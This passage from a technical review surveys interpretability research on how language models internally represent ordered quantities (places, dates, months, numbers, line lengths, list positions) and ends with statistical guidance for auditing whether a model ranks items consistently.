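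A probe can score well even if the model has no map. If the model records only which country a place is in, the probe can learn a location for each country and put every place at its country's centre, so the geometry comes from the experimenter's labels. To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with a whole country or century left out and measured error on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Leaving out a place's country raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16, and the probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Leaving out a person's century barely changed the error (0.115 to 0.119). Dates therefore look more like a real scale than places do, although overlapping categories for periods could produce the same result.

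The spelling of a name also reveals a good deal about where a place is. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) estimates that spelling accounts for half to two-thirds of the probes' scores on places in the world and the United States. The models' activity supplied 63% to 77% of what spelling left unexplained (70% would mean, for example, that spelling alone scored 0.5 and the activity scored 0.85), so the models do encode where these places are. For New York, the scores don't distinguish a map of the city from clues in the names.

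None of this shows that a model uses the information. But when Gurnee and Tegmark set one date-sensitive neuron to various fixed values, the model changed its guesses about which decade a song, a film and a book came from.

### Moving a birth year

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, used partial least squares to look for the directions of activity that vary most closely with a model's own answers. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions accounted for 91% of the variation in the birth years the model gave. They then pushed the activity along one direction at a time and asked the question again.

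The unedited model correctly gave 1902 as the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year. As the push along the fifth direction went from strongly negative to strongly positive, the answer moved through 1880, 1882, 1902, 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012. The first direction best predicted birth years but worked less well for changing the answer. A moderate push backwards gave 1619, and a stronger one gave 1815. Pushes along a population direction raised the model's answer for the population of Zittau, a German town, from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the world. The answers along the fifth direction and the population direction stayed in order, but the steps between them were very uneven.

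How accurately a quantity can be read also doesn't always predict how reliably it can be controlled. Elevation was the hardest of the six properties to read, with only 43% of the variation explained, yet pushing along its direction had one of the steadiest effects (a rank correlation of 0.88 between push and answer). Longitude had one of the least steady effects, at 0.55. It wraps around at 180°, so no single direction could represent it fully.

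In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked models to compare two quantities instead of giving one, for example by asking whether the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. They shifted the model's internal activity for the second person along a birth-year direction and left its activity for the first person unchanged. In Llama 3 8B, this changed more answers than shifting the activity in a random direction, and the same was true for death years. The difference was small for latitude, where the model was barely better than guessing even without the shift.

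This is close to what rank comparison predicts, but the measure counts every changed answer, whichever way the date moved. For example, Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, so changing Messi's birth year to 2020 should not affect the answer, while changing it to 1950 should reverse it. Counting only the changes that should follow from the new date would be a much stronger test of whether the model compares two positions.

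### Why months need two coordinates

The months form a cycle, because January follows December. Suppose we place them on a line with neighbours always one unit apart. Going round the year takes twelve steps and ends where it began, so six steps must go up and six down, which forces some months to share a position. For example, if the months go up from December to June and back down again, January shares a position with November, February with October, and so on for five pairs. To give every month its own position, we have to make at least one step longer than the rest.

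A second coordinate solves the problem. Number the months from 1 to 12 and give month k the coordinates cos(30° × k) and sin(30° × k):

| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.50 | 0 |

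The first coordinate is the folded line, on which the same five pairs of months still have the same value, and the second coordinate separates the months in each pair. Every month is now 0.52 from each of its neighbours, and this includes the distance from December to January.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circles like this for months and weekdays in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). To test whether the models used them, they gave Mistral and Llama questions such as "Four months from January is". They fitted a probe that mapped the activity at the month's name onto the circle. They then erased the month by setting that activity to its average over all the questions, and added back only the point on the circle for a different month. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the one for the new month almost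 as much as replacing the whole layer's activity did. The point's two coordinates are therefore enough for the model to identify the month in the question.

Having a circle isn't enough for a model to do the sum, though. GPT-2 has one for months but answered only 10 of the 144 month questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Llama answered 143 correctly.

### Seven points or a ring?

Engels and colleagues also asked whether the weekday circle represents times between the days. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as though the circle represented time continuously.

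In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were small. Clock times moved a day by at most 6°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts. They then moved a weekday halfway to the next one along the circle and had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted hour changed by about a minute. An equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model does encode the time of day, but along a different direction from the day of the week.

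Moving the activity steadily around the circle in an early layer barely changed the model's output near each day but changed it quickly in between. This suggests that the model represents the days as seven separate points that happen to lie in a circle. That is perhaps unsurprising, since weekdays are discrete, and the result may not carry over to continuous quantities such as colour.

### Letting the shapes compete

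A researcher who looks only for circles may miss a shape that fits better. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) therefore compared several shapes, including lines, semicircles, circles and separate clusters. For each shape, they calculated how far apart the items should be, then searched for a linear projection of the model's activity that matched those distances on new examples.

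Calendar dates fitted a circle best, and lengths of time fitted a line with logarithmic spacing. City locations fitted a sphere better than the flat map that Gurnee and Tegmark assumed in their probes. The shape depends partly on the task, since the same calendar dates formed clusters when the model was asked who had been born in summer.

The comparisons were often close, so the team broke ties by resampling its data 500 times, which can make a tiny difference look certain without adding new evidence. The team also added noise to just the two dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B's activity that it had identified as carrying dates, and the model's accuracy fell. Noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This is good evidence that the two dimensions carry dates, but it doesn't show how the dates are arranged, because noise would lower accuracy just as much if they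 lay on a line.

A model can arrange the months in a good circle and still answer date questions badly. In the main date task, models had to say which of three people did something first in the year, so guessing gives 33%. Qwen2.5 3B's months fit a circle better than Llama 3.1 70B's, but Qwen scored 36% and Llama scored 93%. A circle is an awkward code for this task because no single direction across it puts all twelve months in order from January to December.

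### Llama adds months in base ten

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February, rather than going halfway round a circle of months.

The addition uses its own circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100. On the circle of period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 6 is at 216° and 8 is at 288°. Their sum is 504°, which is 144° after subtracting a full turn. This is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. The circle of period 2 encodes whether a number is odd or even, and the circles with larger periods help determine the tens digit.

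The best evidence comes from moving activity between prompts. When the team moved the activity that encodes the sum in "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Moving activity from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. This second transfer worked in over 60% of cases and never made the model name a month. At this stage, the model still represented 9 and 21 differently, although both lead to September, so it had not yet converted the sum to a month number from 1 to 12.

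The model relies heavily on a group of 28 neurons in one layer to add. Silencing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86%.

This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, who edited the circle at the name of the month, where it represents the starting month. Their interventions lost their effect around layers 15 to 17, when the model copies that information to the end of the question. The addition that Feucht and colleagues found happens just afterwards, in layer 18. No month circle can be reliably read at the end of the question until layers 22 to 25. The model seems to use the circle to represent the input and the answer, and ordinary numbers for the calculation between them. So far this is known only for one model and for questions that involve counting forwards.

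### One scale or several circles?

Numbers themselves might lie on a single scale of magnitude, or on a set of circles like those used for addition. The two codes disagree about which numbers are alike:

| Pair | Distance on a logarithmic scale | Angle on a circle of period 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 0.079 | 36° |
| 50 and 51 | 0.009 | 36° |
| 50 and 60 | 0.079 | 0° |

Earlier studies found evidence for logarithmic scales, evenly spaced scales and a separate circle for each digit. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tried to resolve this by measuring how far apart models place 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000. In the best layers of Llama 3 8B, differences between the numbers' logarithms accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation in distance, while differences between the numbers themselves accounted for only 14% to 32%. Cacioli also found that magnitude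 mattered much more than the number of digits.

That is good evidence against an evenly spaced scale, but it does little to show whether the model uses circles. Of the 17 test numbers from 10 upwards, only the number 15 does not end in zero, so they could hardly reveal a code for the last digit. The number of digits is a coarse measure of magnitude and does not identify the digits. Cacioli never checked for periodic patterns, because the plan was to do so only if the scales fitted badly.

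Other work finds both periodic and logarithmic codes. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports that different families of models develop equivalent periodic codes for numbers. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a linear probe can recover the logarithm of a number from Mistral 7B almost perfectly, whether the number is in decimal or scientific notation. The same kind of probe explained only 51% of the variation for numbers in real scientific papers, so the near-perfect score is partly due to the uniform test sentences.

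A model can use both codes at once. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, found that a version of Qwen2.5 trained on mathematics encodes the numbers 1 to 9 by magnitude along one direction and by odd or even along another, at an angle of 88.8° to the first. Odd or even is a periodic code with period 2. The angles of a periodic code are convenient for adding numbers, while a magnitude scale is convenient for comparing them.

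Interventions are the best way to tell which code a model uses for a given task. For addition, Feucht and colleagues' results clearly favour a circular code. The evidence that models compare numbers on a scale is less consistent. Cacioli pushed activity along a magnitude direction and found that in early layers this changed comparisons about four times as much as random pushes did, but in later layers, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, it had almost no effect. The models also compared durations and distances no better than chance, although their activity for both followed a logarithmic scale.

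To compare 110 cm with 1.2 m on a single scale, a model would first have to convert them to the same unit. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) found that models rely heavily on two cruder cues: which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. When the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, these cues explained 76% of the variation in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's preferences, and the true difference in size explained 2%. Changing the activity that carries either cue shifted the answers.

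The models were still more accurate when the quantities were further apart, which looks just like a symbolic distance effect. This is probably because the two cues tend to conflict when quantities in different units are close. A distance effect is therefore weaker evidence of a single scale for items with several parts than for the arbitrary pictures in the seven-item test.

### Does each order have its own axis?

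Singh, whose small transformers arranged items along a line and then partly lost that arrangement, also studied a pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Singh gave it the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months and size words from "tiny" to "gigantic", one at a time with no surrounding sentence.

Zero lay far from the other digits along the first principal component, perhaps because writers use it so differently. The digits were ordered along the second component, where their position had a correlation of 0.81 with rank. The correlation was only 0.41 for months, and the size words fell in between. Singh interprets the low correlation for months as a sign that they form a cycle, but twelve months on a perfect circle can give any correlation from 0 to 0.79, depending on the direction along which their positions are measured. For ten digits on a circle the maximum is 0.80, so 0.81 is also weak evidence that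 the digits lie on a line.

The probe directions for digits, months and sizes were nearly at right angles in every layer, with cosines below 0.2. Singh concludes that the model has a separate axis for each domain and no general direction for "more". This may be right, but each probe was trained on only about a dozen items in a space of more than a thousand dimensions, and much of its direction would therefore reflect quirks of those particular words. Two such probes could be nearly at right angles even if the model had a shared axis. Using the digit probe to rank the size words would be a better test. Singh studied only one small model and made no interventions.

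Heinzerling and Inui's edits suggest that the representations of different numeric properties partly overlap, because pushing along the direction for one property also changed the answers about others. In Llama 2 7B, the average correlation between push and answer was 0.65 for the intended property and 0.53 for the others. In Llama 2 13B, it was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. Some of this effect is reasonable, since people born later usually die later too. The rest could come from a general direction running from small to large, with the larger model adding more specific ones.

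Even within a single domain, a model may use different axes for different tasks. Hu and colleagues put the numbers 1 to 9 into sentences about counting, comparing, adding and other tasks. The numbers kept almost the same layout relative to each other, but the main directions for one task usually captured less than 20% of the variation in another. The angles that Singh measured between isolated words may therefore change when those words appear in a sentence and the model has to compare them.

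## How do language models track position, count and order of mention?

A prompt might state that Ben is shorter than Ana and taller than Carl. The order from tallest to shortest is Ana, Ben, Carl, but the prompt names Ben first. A language model has to keep track of both orders, and its internal representation of word order can look a lot like its representation of rank.

An attention head compares tokens by their content, so a transformer needs an extra signal to tell "Ana beats Ben" from "Ben beats Ana". GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's embedding. Many newer models, including Qwen3, instead rotate the vectors that a head compares. The rotation angle is proportional to the token's position, so the comparison also depends on how far apart two tokens are. Both methods give positions in tokens, so the model must compute the number of characters or facts so far if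 a task depends on it.

### Counting characters in a line

Emails and source code often break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In its main example, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The word "tin" and the space before it would bring the line to 46 characters, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The model receives only token numbers, which don't show how many characters each token contains.

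Attention heads in the first layer roughly estimate the count. One of them attends to the last line break for about four tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. While it attends to the break, it contributes an estimate of 5 to 20 characters. After that, it contributes about 40, adjusted up if the recent tokens are long and down if they are short. Five such heads together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and a second layer refines the estimate.

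When the team averaged the model's activity for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve that needed six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The count is therefore not on a straight scale, even though a linear probe explains 98.5% of the variation in it. A separate algorithm extracts directions, called features, from the activity, and ten of them divide the curve into overlapping stretches. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Overlapping ranges like these bend a scale into a curve, as they do in the brain's code for rank.

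The model compares the count with the line width in five steps:

1. The token for each line break carries the length of the line it ended, here about 50, as a point on a second curve.
2. At the current word, the model has the count of 42 on the first curve. Matching points on the two curves are barely aligned at this stage, with cosines of at most about 0.25.
3. An attention head called a boundary head rotates one curve relative to the other, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The cosine at the match is now close to 1, and the head attends strongly to the line break when the current line is nearly full.
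4. Other boundary heads do the same with different offsets. One head alone would give similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but the sum of their outputs separates all the values in that range. In the example, 8 characters remain.
5. Near the end of the network, the number of remaining characters and the length of the likely next word vary in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate the words that fit from those that don't. With its space, "aluminum" needs 9 characters, so the model breaks the line.

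The third step wouldn't work on a straight scale. An attention head scores a match by multiplying coordinates and adding up the products. With one coordinate each, the score for a count of 42 and a width of 50 would be 42 × 50, and it would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the width. On a circle, the score is the cosine of the angle between the two points, so it is highest when they line up. A rotation can move the peak to any offset.

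One circle gives a very broad peak, however. Suppose each character is a turn of 2°. Adding circles that turn by 4° and 6° uses six dimensions in all and gives these average scores:

| Characters away from the best match | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One circle | 1 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Three circles | 1 | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.33 | 0 |

The extra circles sharpen the peak, but they also make the score fall below zero and then rise again further away. Gurnee and colleagues found similar ripples in Claude's curve, which is close to a combination of such circles.

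Their interventions show that the model uses the curve. Erasing its six dimensions substantially harmed predictions only where the next token was a line break, and replacing the activity for a count of 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. They also inserted "@@", which marks a place to start counting in some records of code changes. Some of the counting heads then attended to it as well as to the line break, and the model stopped predicting a new line. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect.

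T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) found similar curves in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Pythia models, and a much less orderly one in GPT-2. Size doesn't explain the difference, since the largest GPT-2 predicted only 20% of line breaks, compared with 64% for a Pythia model about a quarter of its size. The difference may instead come from how much wrapped text their training data contained. T-Tech didn't intervene on the models, so its results don't show that they count the same way Claude does.

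### Brackets, indentation, tables and numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for similar curves in four other tasks, using two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3 4B. They averaged each model's activity for every value of a quantity, such as each indentation level in Python code, and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variation between the averages. For numeric magnitude, they grouped numbers by power of ten.

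| | Probe score on new examples | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | At least 98% correct | 1 |
| Bracket depth | 53–57% correct | 1 |
| Indentation | 94–95% correct | 2–3 |
| Table row | 75–82% correct | 1–4 |
| Numeric magnitude | 54–69% of variation explained | 4–5 |

They conclude that table columns and bracket depth have clean one-dimensional curves like the one for character counts. But if one straight direction captures over 90% of the variation, the representations can curve only slightly away from it. For brackets in the smaller Gemma model, the direction mostly separates depth 0 from the other depths, since the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. The bracket probe was also at least 99% accurate on its training examples, so it had largely memorised them.

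Bassi and Tomar found no clear curve for numeric magnitude in any model. The averages weren't in order along the main components, and none of the top 20 features in either Gemma model rose or fell steadily with magnitude. This seems to conflict with the logarithmic scales that Cacioli found, but Cacioli used 26 chosen numbers in controlled sentences, while Bassi and Tomar took numbers from web text, where one number may be a price and another a year.

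They suggest that a model forms a clean curve when it can tell the value from the token alone, and a messier one when it has to combine information from several places. Their own examples don't fit this well, because in a run of three opening brackets the same character appears at three different depths, and the marks that separate table columns are also identical.

In the patching test, they took the three directions along which the averages differed most and replaced a token's coordinates along them with those of a token that had a different value. Except for numeric magnitude, this lowered probe accuracy by 26 to 83 percentage points, while patching three random directions lowered it by at most one. The comparison was less clear for numeric magnitude, because patching random directions also made the probe considerably worse in Qwen, and the larger Gemma's probe was worse than guessing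 the average even before patching.

These controls show that the information is concentrated in a few directions, as the paper says. In their conference abstract, Bassi and Tomar make the stronger claim that patching "causally confirms" that the subspaces carry the relevant information. But the test measured only the probe's answers. Swapping the directions that best distinguish the values will make the probe fail whether or not the model uses those directions. A test of whether the model uses them would check whether it closes the wrong number of brackets after the swap.

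### Finding a fact by its place in the list

Suppose a prompt puts coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. To answer questions about the boxes, a model has to connect each one with its contents, which researchers call binding. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) found a direction in Llama 2 7B's activations along which boxes lie in the order the prompt mentions them. When they shifted the activations for Box Z one step in this direction, the model answered that the box contained the stone. Two steps gave the map, and further steps continued through the list, with some items repeated or skipped.

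A later paper, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), describes this order as a pointer. In its account, a model marks each character or object as the first or second of its kind. The model stores one copy of the mark beside the information and another where it will need that information. An attention head then retrieves the information by matching the two copies.

Language models also use pointers other than place in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) separated three kinds of pointer by copying activity from one prompt into another. In the receiving prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The copied activity came from a question about Ann in a prompt where she was second and loved pie. The model should answer "jam" if the activity carried her place in the list, "ale" if it carried her name, and "pie" if it pointed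 directly to the original answer.

With 20 pairs or triples in the prompt, the model relied mainly on place at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, place explained only about 20% of answers. The model often chose a nearby item instead, and it relied more on the other two pointers. A formula combining all three pointers matched Gemma 2 2B's distribution of answers with a similarity of about 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula using place alone scored about 0.44, worse than treating every item as equally likely.

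### The ordinal vector

In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) asked whether a model represents "the second fact" the same way in every prompt. Each prompt listed facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", then asked what one person eats. Zhou recorded the model's activity at the end of the question and subtracted the activity for a question about the first fact from the activity for a question about the second. Averaging this difference over many prompts gave an ordinal vector.

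Zhou then added this vector once, while the model processed a question about the first fact in a new prompt with new names and foods. If the code is shared, the model should answer with the new prompt's second fact. Across all 12 possible moves from one of four facts to another, Qwen2.5 7B gave the intended answer in 84% of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36%. Random vectors of the same length almost never produced the intended answer.

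Zhou explains this with a simple formula. After a question about fact p, the model's activity is roughly

c + a(p),

where c depends on the prompt and a(p) is an address shared by all prompts. Switching from the first fact to the second therefore changes the activity by a(2) − a(1), whatever the facts are about. If the prompt lists two facts in the opposite order, the same two questions should produce the opposite change, and they did, with cosines of −0.93 in Qwen, −0.82 in Gemma and −0.85 in Llama. The fit is only approximate. The addresses explained 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen and 49% in Llama, but just 29% in Gemma.

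The addresses are based on the order of facts, not of names or tokens. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. Vectors chosen by the order of facts gave the intended answer in 65% of such cases in Qwen, while those chosen by the order of names never did. When Zhou added filler text to separate order from distance, the vector selected the fact at the right position in the order much more often than the fact at the right distance.

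In lists of eight facts, the addresses form an ordered chain that gets more crowded towards the end. The gap between the last two addresses was 13% to 44% as wide as the gap between the first two, depending on the model. Addresses with more space around them were easier to reach, and the first fact was the easiest. This crowding could help explain why Gur-Arieh and colleagues' models picked nearby items in the middle of long lists.

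The code seems to develop early in pretraining. After 5 billion tokens, the change between two questions in OLMo 2 7B was almost the same whichever order the facts came in, as if the model were tracking the people. By 42 billion tokens, the change reversed when the order of the facts did, although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

### One code for several relations

The ordinal vector also carries over between relations. Zhou calculated it separately for the things people eat, the things they own, the places they have visited, their jobs, and the instruments or sports they play. Vectors for the same move had cosine similarities of 0.79 to 0.96 between relations, compared with 0.18 to 0.38 for different moves. Vectors from other relations worked nearly as well as a relation's own, succeeding 70% of the time in Qwen (compared with 72% for the relation's own), 46%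 in Gemma (compared with 47%), and 16% in Llama (compared with 18%).

Singh, by contrast, found nearly perpendicular directions for digits, months and sizes. The difference makes sense, because the address of the second fact works the same way whatever the fact is, while knowing that July follows June doesn't help compare the sizes of a mouse and a horse. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zhou averaged over many prompts, which removes the effects of particular words that could have hidden a shared axis in Singh's probes. Zhou's relations also all connected a person with a thing in very similar sentences.

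A related study leaves it less clear how far the code is shared. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, gave each person several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. The activity for these attributes formed a grid, with the order the text introduced people along one side and the order of the relations along the other. Moving an attribute's activity across the grid changed how strongly the model favoured that attribute as an answer.

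A probe fitted to one topic often decoded the grid poorly in another, but did better after the team shifted the activity. This would fit Zhou's formula, in which each prompt has its own c. However, the team's formula for the shift uses a separate average for each cell of the grid, and such shifts would line up the average positions in any two grids, even unrelated ones.

### How a probe can mistake order of mention for rank

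Suppose a prompt states that A is above B, B is above C, and so on down to G. The items first appear in the order A to G, which is also their rank order. A probe trained to predict rank on such prompts would do well even if the model represented only the order of mention.

An intervention might not expose the mistake. Pushing activity along the direction for order of mention moves the answer from one listed item to the next, as in the experiment with the boxes, and here the next listed item is also the next in rank. Behaviour could be misleading too, because a model that retrieves items by their place in a list does best with those at the ends and confuses neighbours more often than distant items. In a list that follows rank, this could look like a terminal-item effect and a symbolic distance effect.

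Scrambling the premises once isn't enough to separate order of mention from rank. If seven items appear in random order, the correlation between the two averages zero but has a standard deviation of 0.41, so a single scramble can easily produce a correlation of 0.4 in either direction. Russin and colleagues repeated each problem in their prompts with ten random orders of the premises, so these chance correlations largely cancel out.

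Even averaged over many shuffles of the premises, order of mention keeps a small bias if every premise names the higher item first, as Russin and colleagues' premises did. In a seven-item list running from A (highest) to G, B is mentioned before C if AB or BC is the earliest of the premises AB, BC and CD, which happens two times out of three. F is always mentioned before G, because the only premise containing G names F first. On average, the higher item is mentioned first 69% of the time across the six neighbouring pairs and 56% of the time across all 21 pairs. Russin and colleagues' tests of familiar orders avoid this problem because those prompts listed no comparisons.

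Wording half the premises the other way round, as "C is below B", removes the bias towards mentioning higher items first. Another method is to begin the prompt with all the names in random order, so that the premises no longer determine which item appears first. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both methods to test models' answers, and they would work equally well for probes. A more direct check is to train a probe on premises listed from the top down and test it on the same premises listed from the bottom up. The probe's output should stay the same if it decodes rank and reverse if it decodes order of mention.

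## What can these findings tell an auditor about a model's world model?

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a language model ranks nine chemicals correctly by toxicity. If the model compares positions on a single scale, a few well-chosen questions reveal much about the untested pairs, but if it looks up each pair separately, each answer is evidence about that pair alone. So besides the model's test score, the auditor needs to know something about its world model, which is its internal representation of how things in a domain are arranged.

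### Four grades of evidence

Evidence that a model uses a ranking comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest:

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can read each item's rank from the model's activity | The activity contains information about rank | The model may not use it |
| The ranks predict the model's answers on untaught pairs | The model answers as if it compared ranks | Another mechanism may give the same answers |
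| Changing an item's rank changes the answers to match | The model uses the rank in that setting | It may do something else in other settings |
| The same change works across wordings and contexts | The model uses one scale fairly generally | Exceptions, and contexts nobody tested |

The second grade is harder to reach with a large language model, because the auditor rarely knows which pairs were in its training data. The closest substitute is to fit the ranks to some of the model's answers and use them to predict the rest. This test is most convincing when it predicts the model's mistakes. If the fitted ranks put arsenic below bleach in toxicity, and the model makes the same mistake on a new question, the ranks have captured something about the model that the true order would not predict.

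The third grade requires an intervention to change the particular answers that the theory predicts will change. If the auditor moves the seventh chemical to a position between the third and fourth, the model should reverse its answers comparing the seventh with the fourth, fifth and sixth, and keep its other 33 answers. Erasing the rank direction made Qwen3-32B's direct answers less accurate, but a general loss of accuracy matches the theory much less specifically than those three reversals would.

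The fourth grade requires more than paraphrasing the question. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that GPT-4o made the same mistakes whatever the phrasing or language of the prompt, but often gave inconsistent results when substantially different prompts relied on the same information. An auditor could ask which of two chemicals is more toxic, then ask for a list sorted by toxicity, then for each chemical's lethal dose. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, propose a measure based on this kind of consistency. Under their measure, a model should respond alike to prompts that mean the same thing and differently to prompts with different intents. An auditor could not tell from consistent responses alone which internal quantity produces them.

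### When the probe supplies the order

With only nine items, a linear probe can fit almost any ranking, even a scrambled one. The auditor should therefore fit it to eight items, predict the ninth, and repeat this for each item. A useless probe that always predicts the average rank of the other eight items gets a correlation of exactly −1 with the true ranks, because leaving out a high number lowers the average. Since zero is the wrong baseline, the auditor should put many scrambled rankings through the same procedure and check that the true one does better than nearly all of them.

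Another control is to run the probe on an untrained network of the same design. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, using networks trained to give directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Their probe identified the taxi's current intersection 10% of the time in an untrained network and 91% to 99% of the time in trained ones, so it was using information the networks had learned in training.

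Neither control detects when a probe is reading a real but different property, such as order of mention or how often a chemical's name appears near the word "poison". The auditor can only detect this with items that rank differently on the two properties.

### Editing a position or editing a word

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, probed the activity of Llama 3.2 3B and also edited it. They gave the model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. A linear probe identified the relation almost perfectly, but every sentence named the relation, so the probe could succeed by recognising words such as "above". The team also tested the probe on new objects, but this doesn't rule out word recognition because the relation words stayed the same. They report no control with scrambled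 labels.

They also looked for a map-like geometry, in which opposite relations point in opposite directions. In a late layer, "left" and "right" were within about 15° of pointing in opposite directions, but "in front" and "behind" were about 84° off. That 84° shrank to 6° when the team kept only the three main components of the probe directions, so the tidy three-dimensional space is partly a result of discarding the other components.

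For the edit, they asked the model where the object was and added one of the six directions to its activity just before it answered. "Above", "below" and "left" each worked in all 100 trials, "right" in 79, "in front" in 62 and "behind" in only 5, or 74% overall. The directions clearly affect the output, but the team counted any answer containing the intended word as a success, so a direction that only made the word "above" more likely would also pass.

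A better test would ask a question whose answer isn't a direction. If the cup starts above the table and the edit moves it below, the model should change its answer about which one a drip from the ceiling would hit first. Similarly, an edit that makes the model state a different rank is weaker evidence than one that changes the comparisons that depend on that rank.

### A nine-item audit

A ranking can pass all these tests and still miss an important exception. For example, if the chemicals are numbered from 1 (most toxic) to 9, the model's answers might follow this order on every pair except one, where it answers that 5 is more toxic than 1.

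Nine items make 36 pairs and 84 triples. A triple is cyclic if its three answers go round in a circle, as when 1 beats 2, 2 beats 5 and 5 beats 1. The auditor can count cyclic triples without examining each one:

cyclic triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2,

where n is the number of items and w is the number of pairs that an item wins. The first term counts all triples. In a triple that isn't cyclic, exactly one item beats the other two, and an item with w wins does this in w(w − 1)/2 triples. The second term therefore counts the triples that aren't cyclic.

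| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| w(w − 1)/2 | 21 | 21 | 15 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to 81, which leaves three cyclic triples: {1, 2, 5}, {1, 3, 5} and {1, 4, 5}. If the model had answered at random, about 21 triples would be cyclic.

A readout of the ranks matches 35 of the model's 36 answers, or 97%. No ranking can match all 36, because the answers contain a cycle. The only ranking that matches 35 gets the exceptional pair wrong, and that pair is the one where the model's answer could get somebody hurt. An auditor who reported that a scale explains 97% of the model's answers would be correct but would have missed that answer.

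The count of cyclic triples can also miss errors. Reversing one pair of items d steps apart creates d − 1 cyclic triples, so reversing two neighbours creates none and leaves the model with a consistent but wrong ranking. The count tests only whether a scale can describe the answers, so the auditor still has to compare that scale with the facts.

One odd answer could also be a slip. The auditor can check by asking about 1 and 5 several more times, swapping which comes first, because a slip seldom recurs the way a stored exception does. In Cheng and Lippl's model, an exception is a correction for one pair, separate from the ranks. If a language model stores its exception this way, erasing the rank direction should leave the answer about 1 and 5 unchanged while many other answers fall to chance. Nobody seems to have tried this. Stored exceptions can also distort the ranks of other items, so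 neighboring pairs are worth retesting.

### Testing how the order is stored

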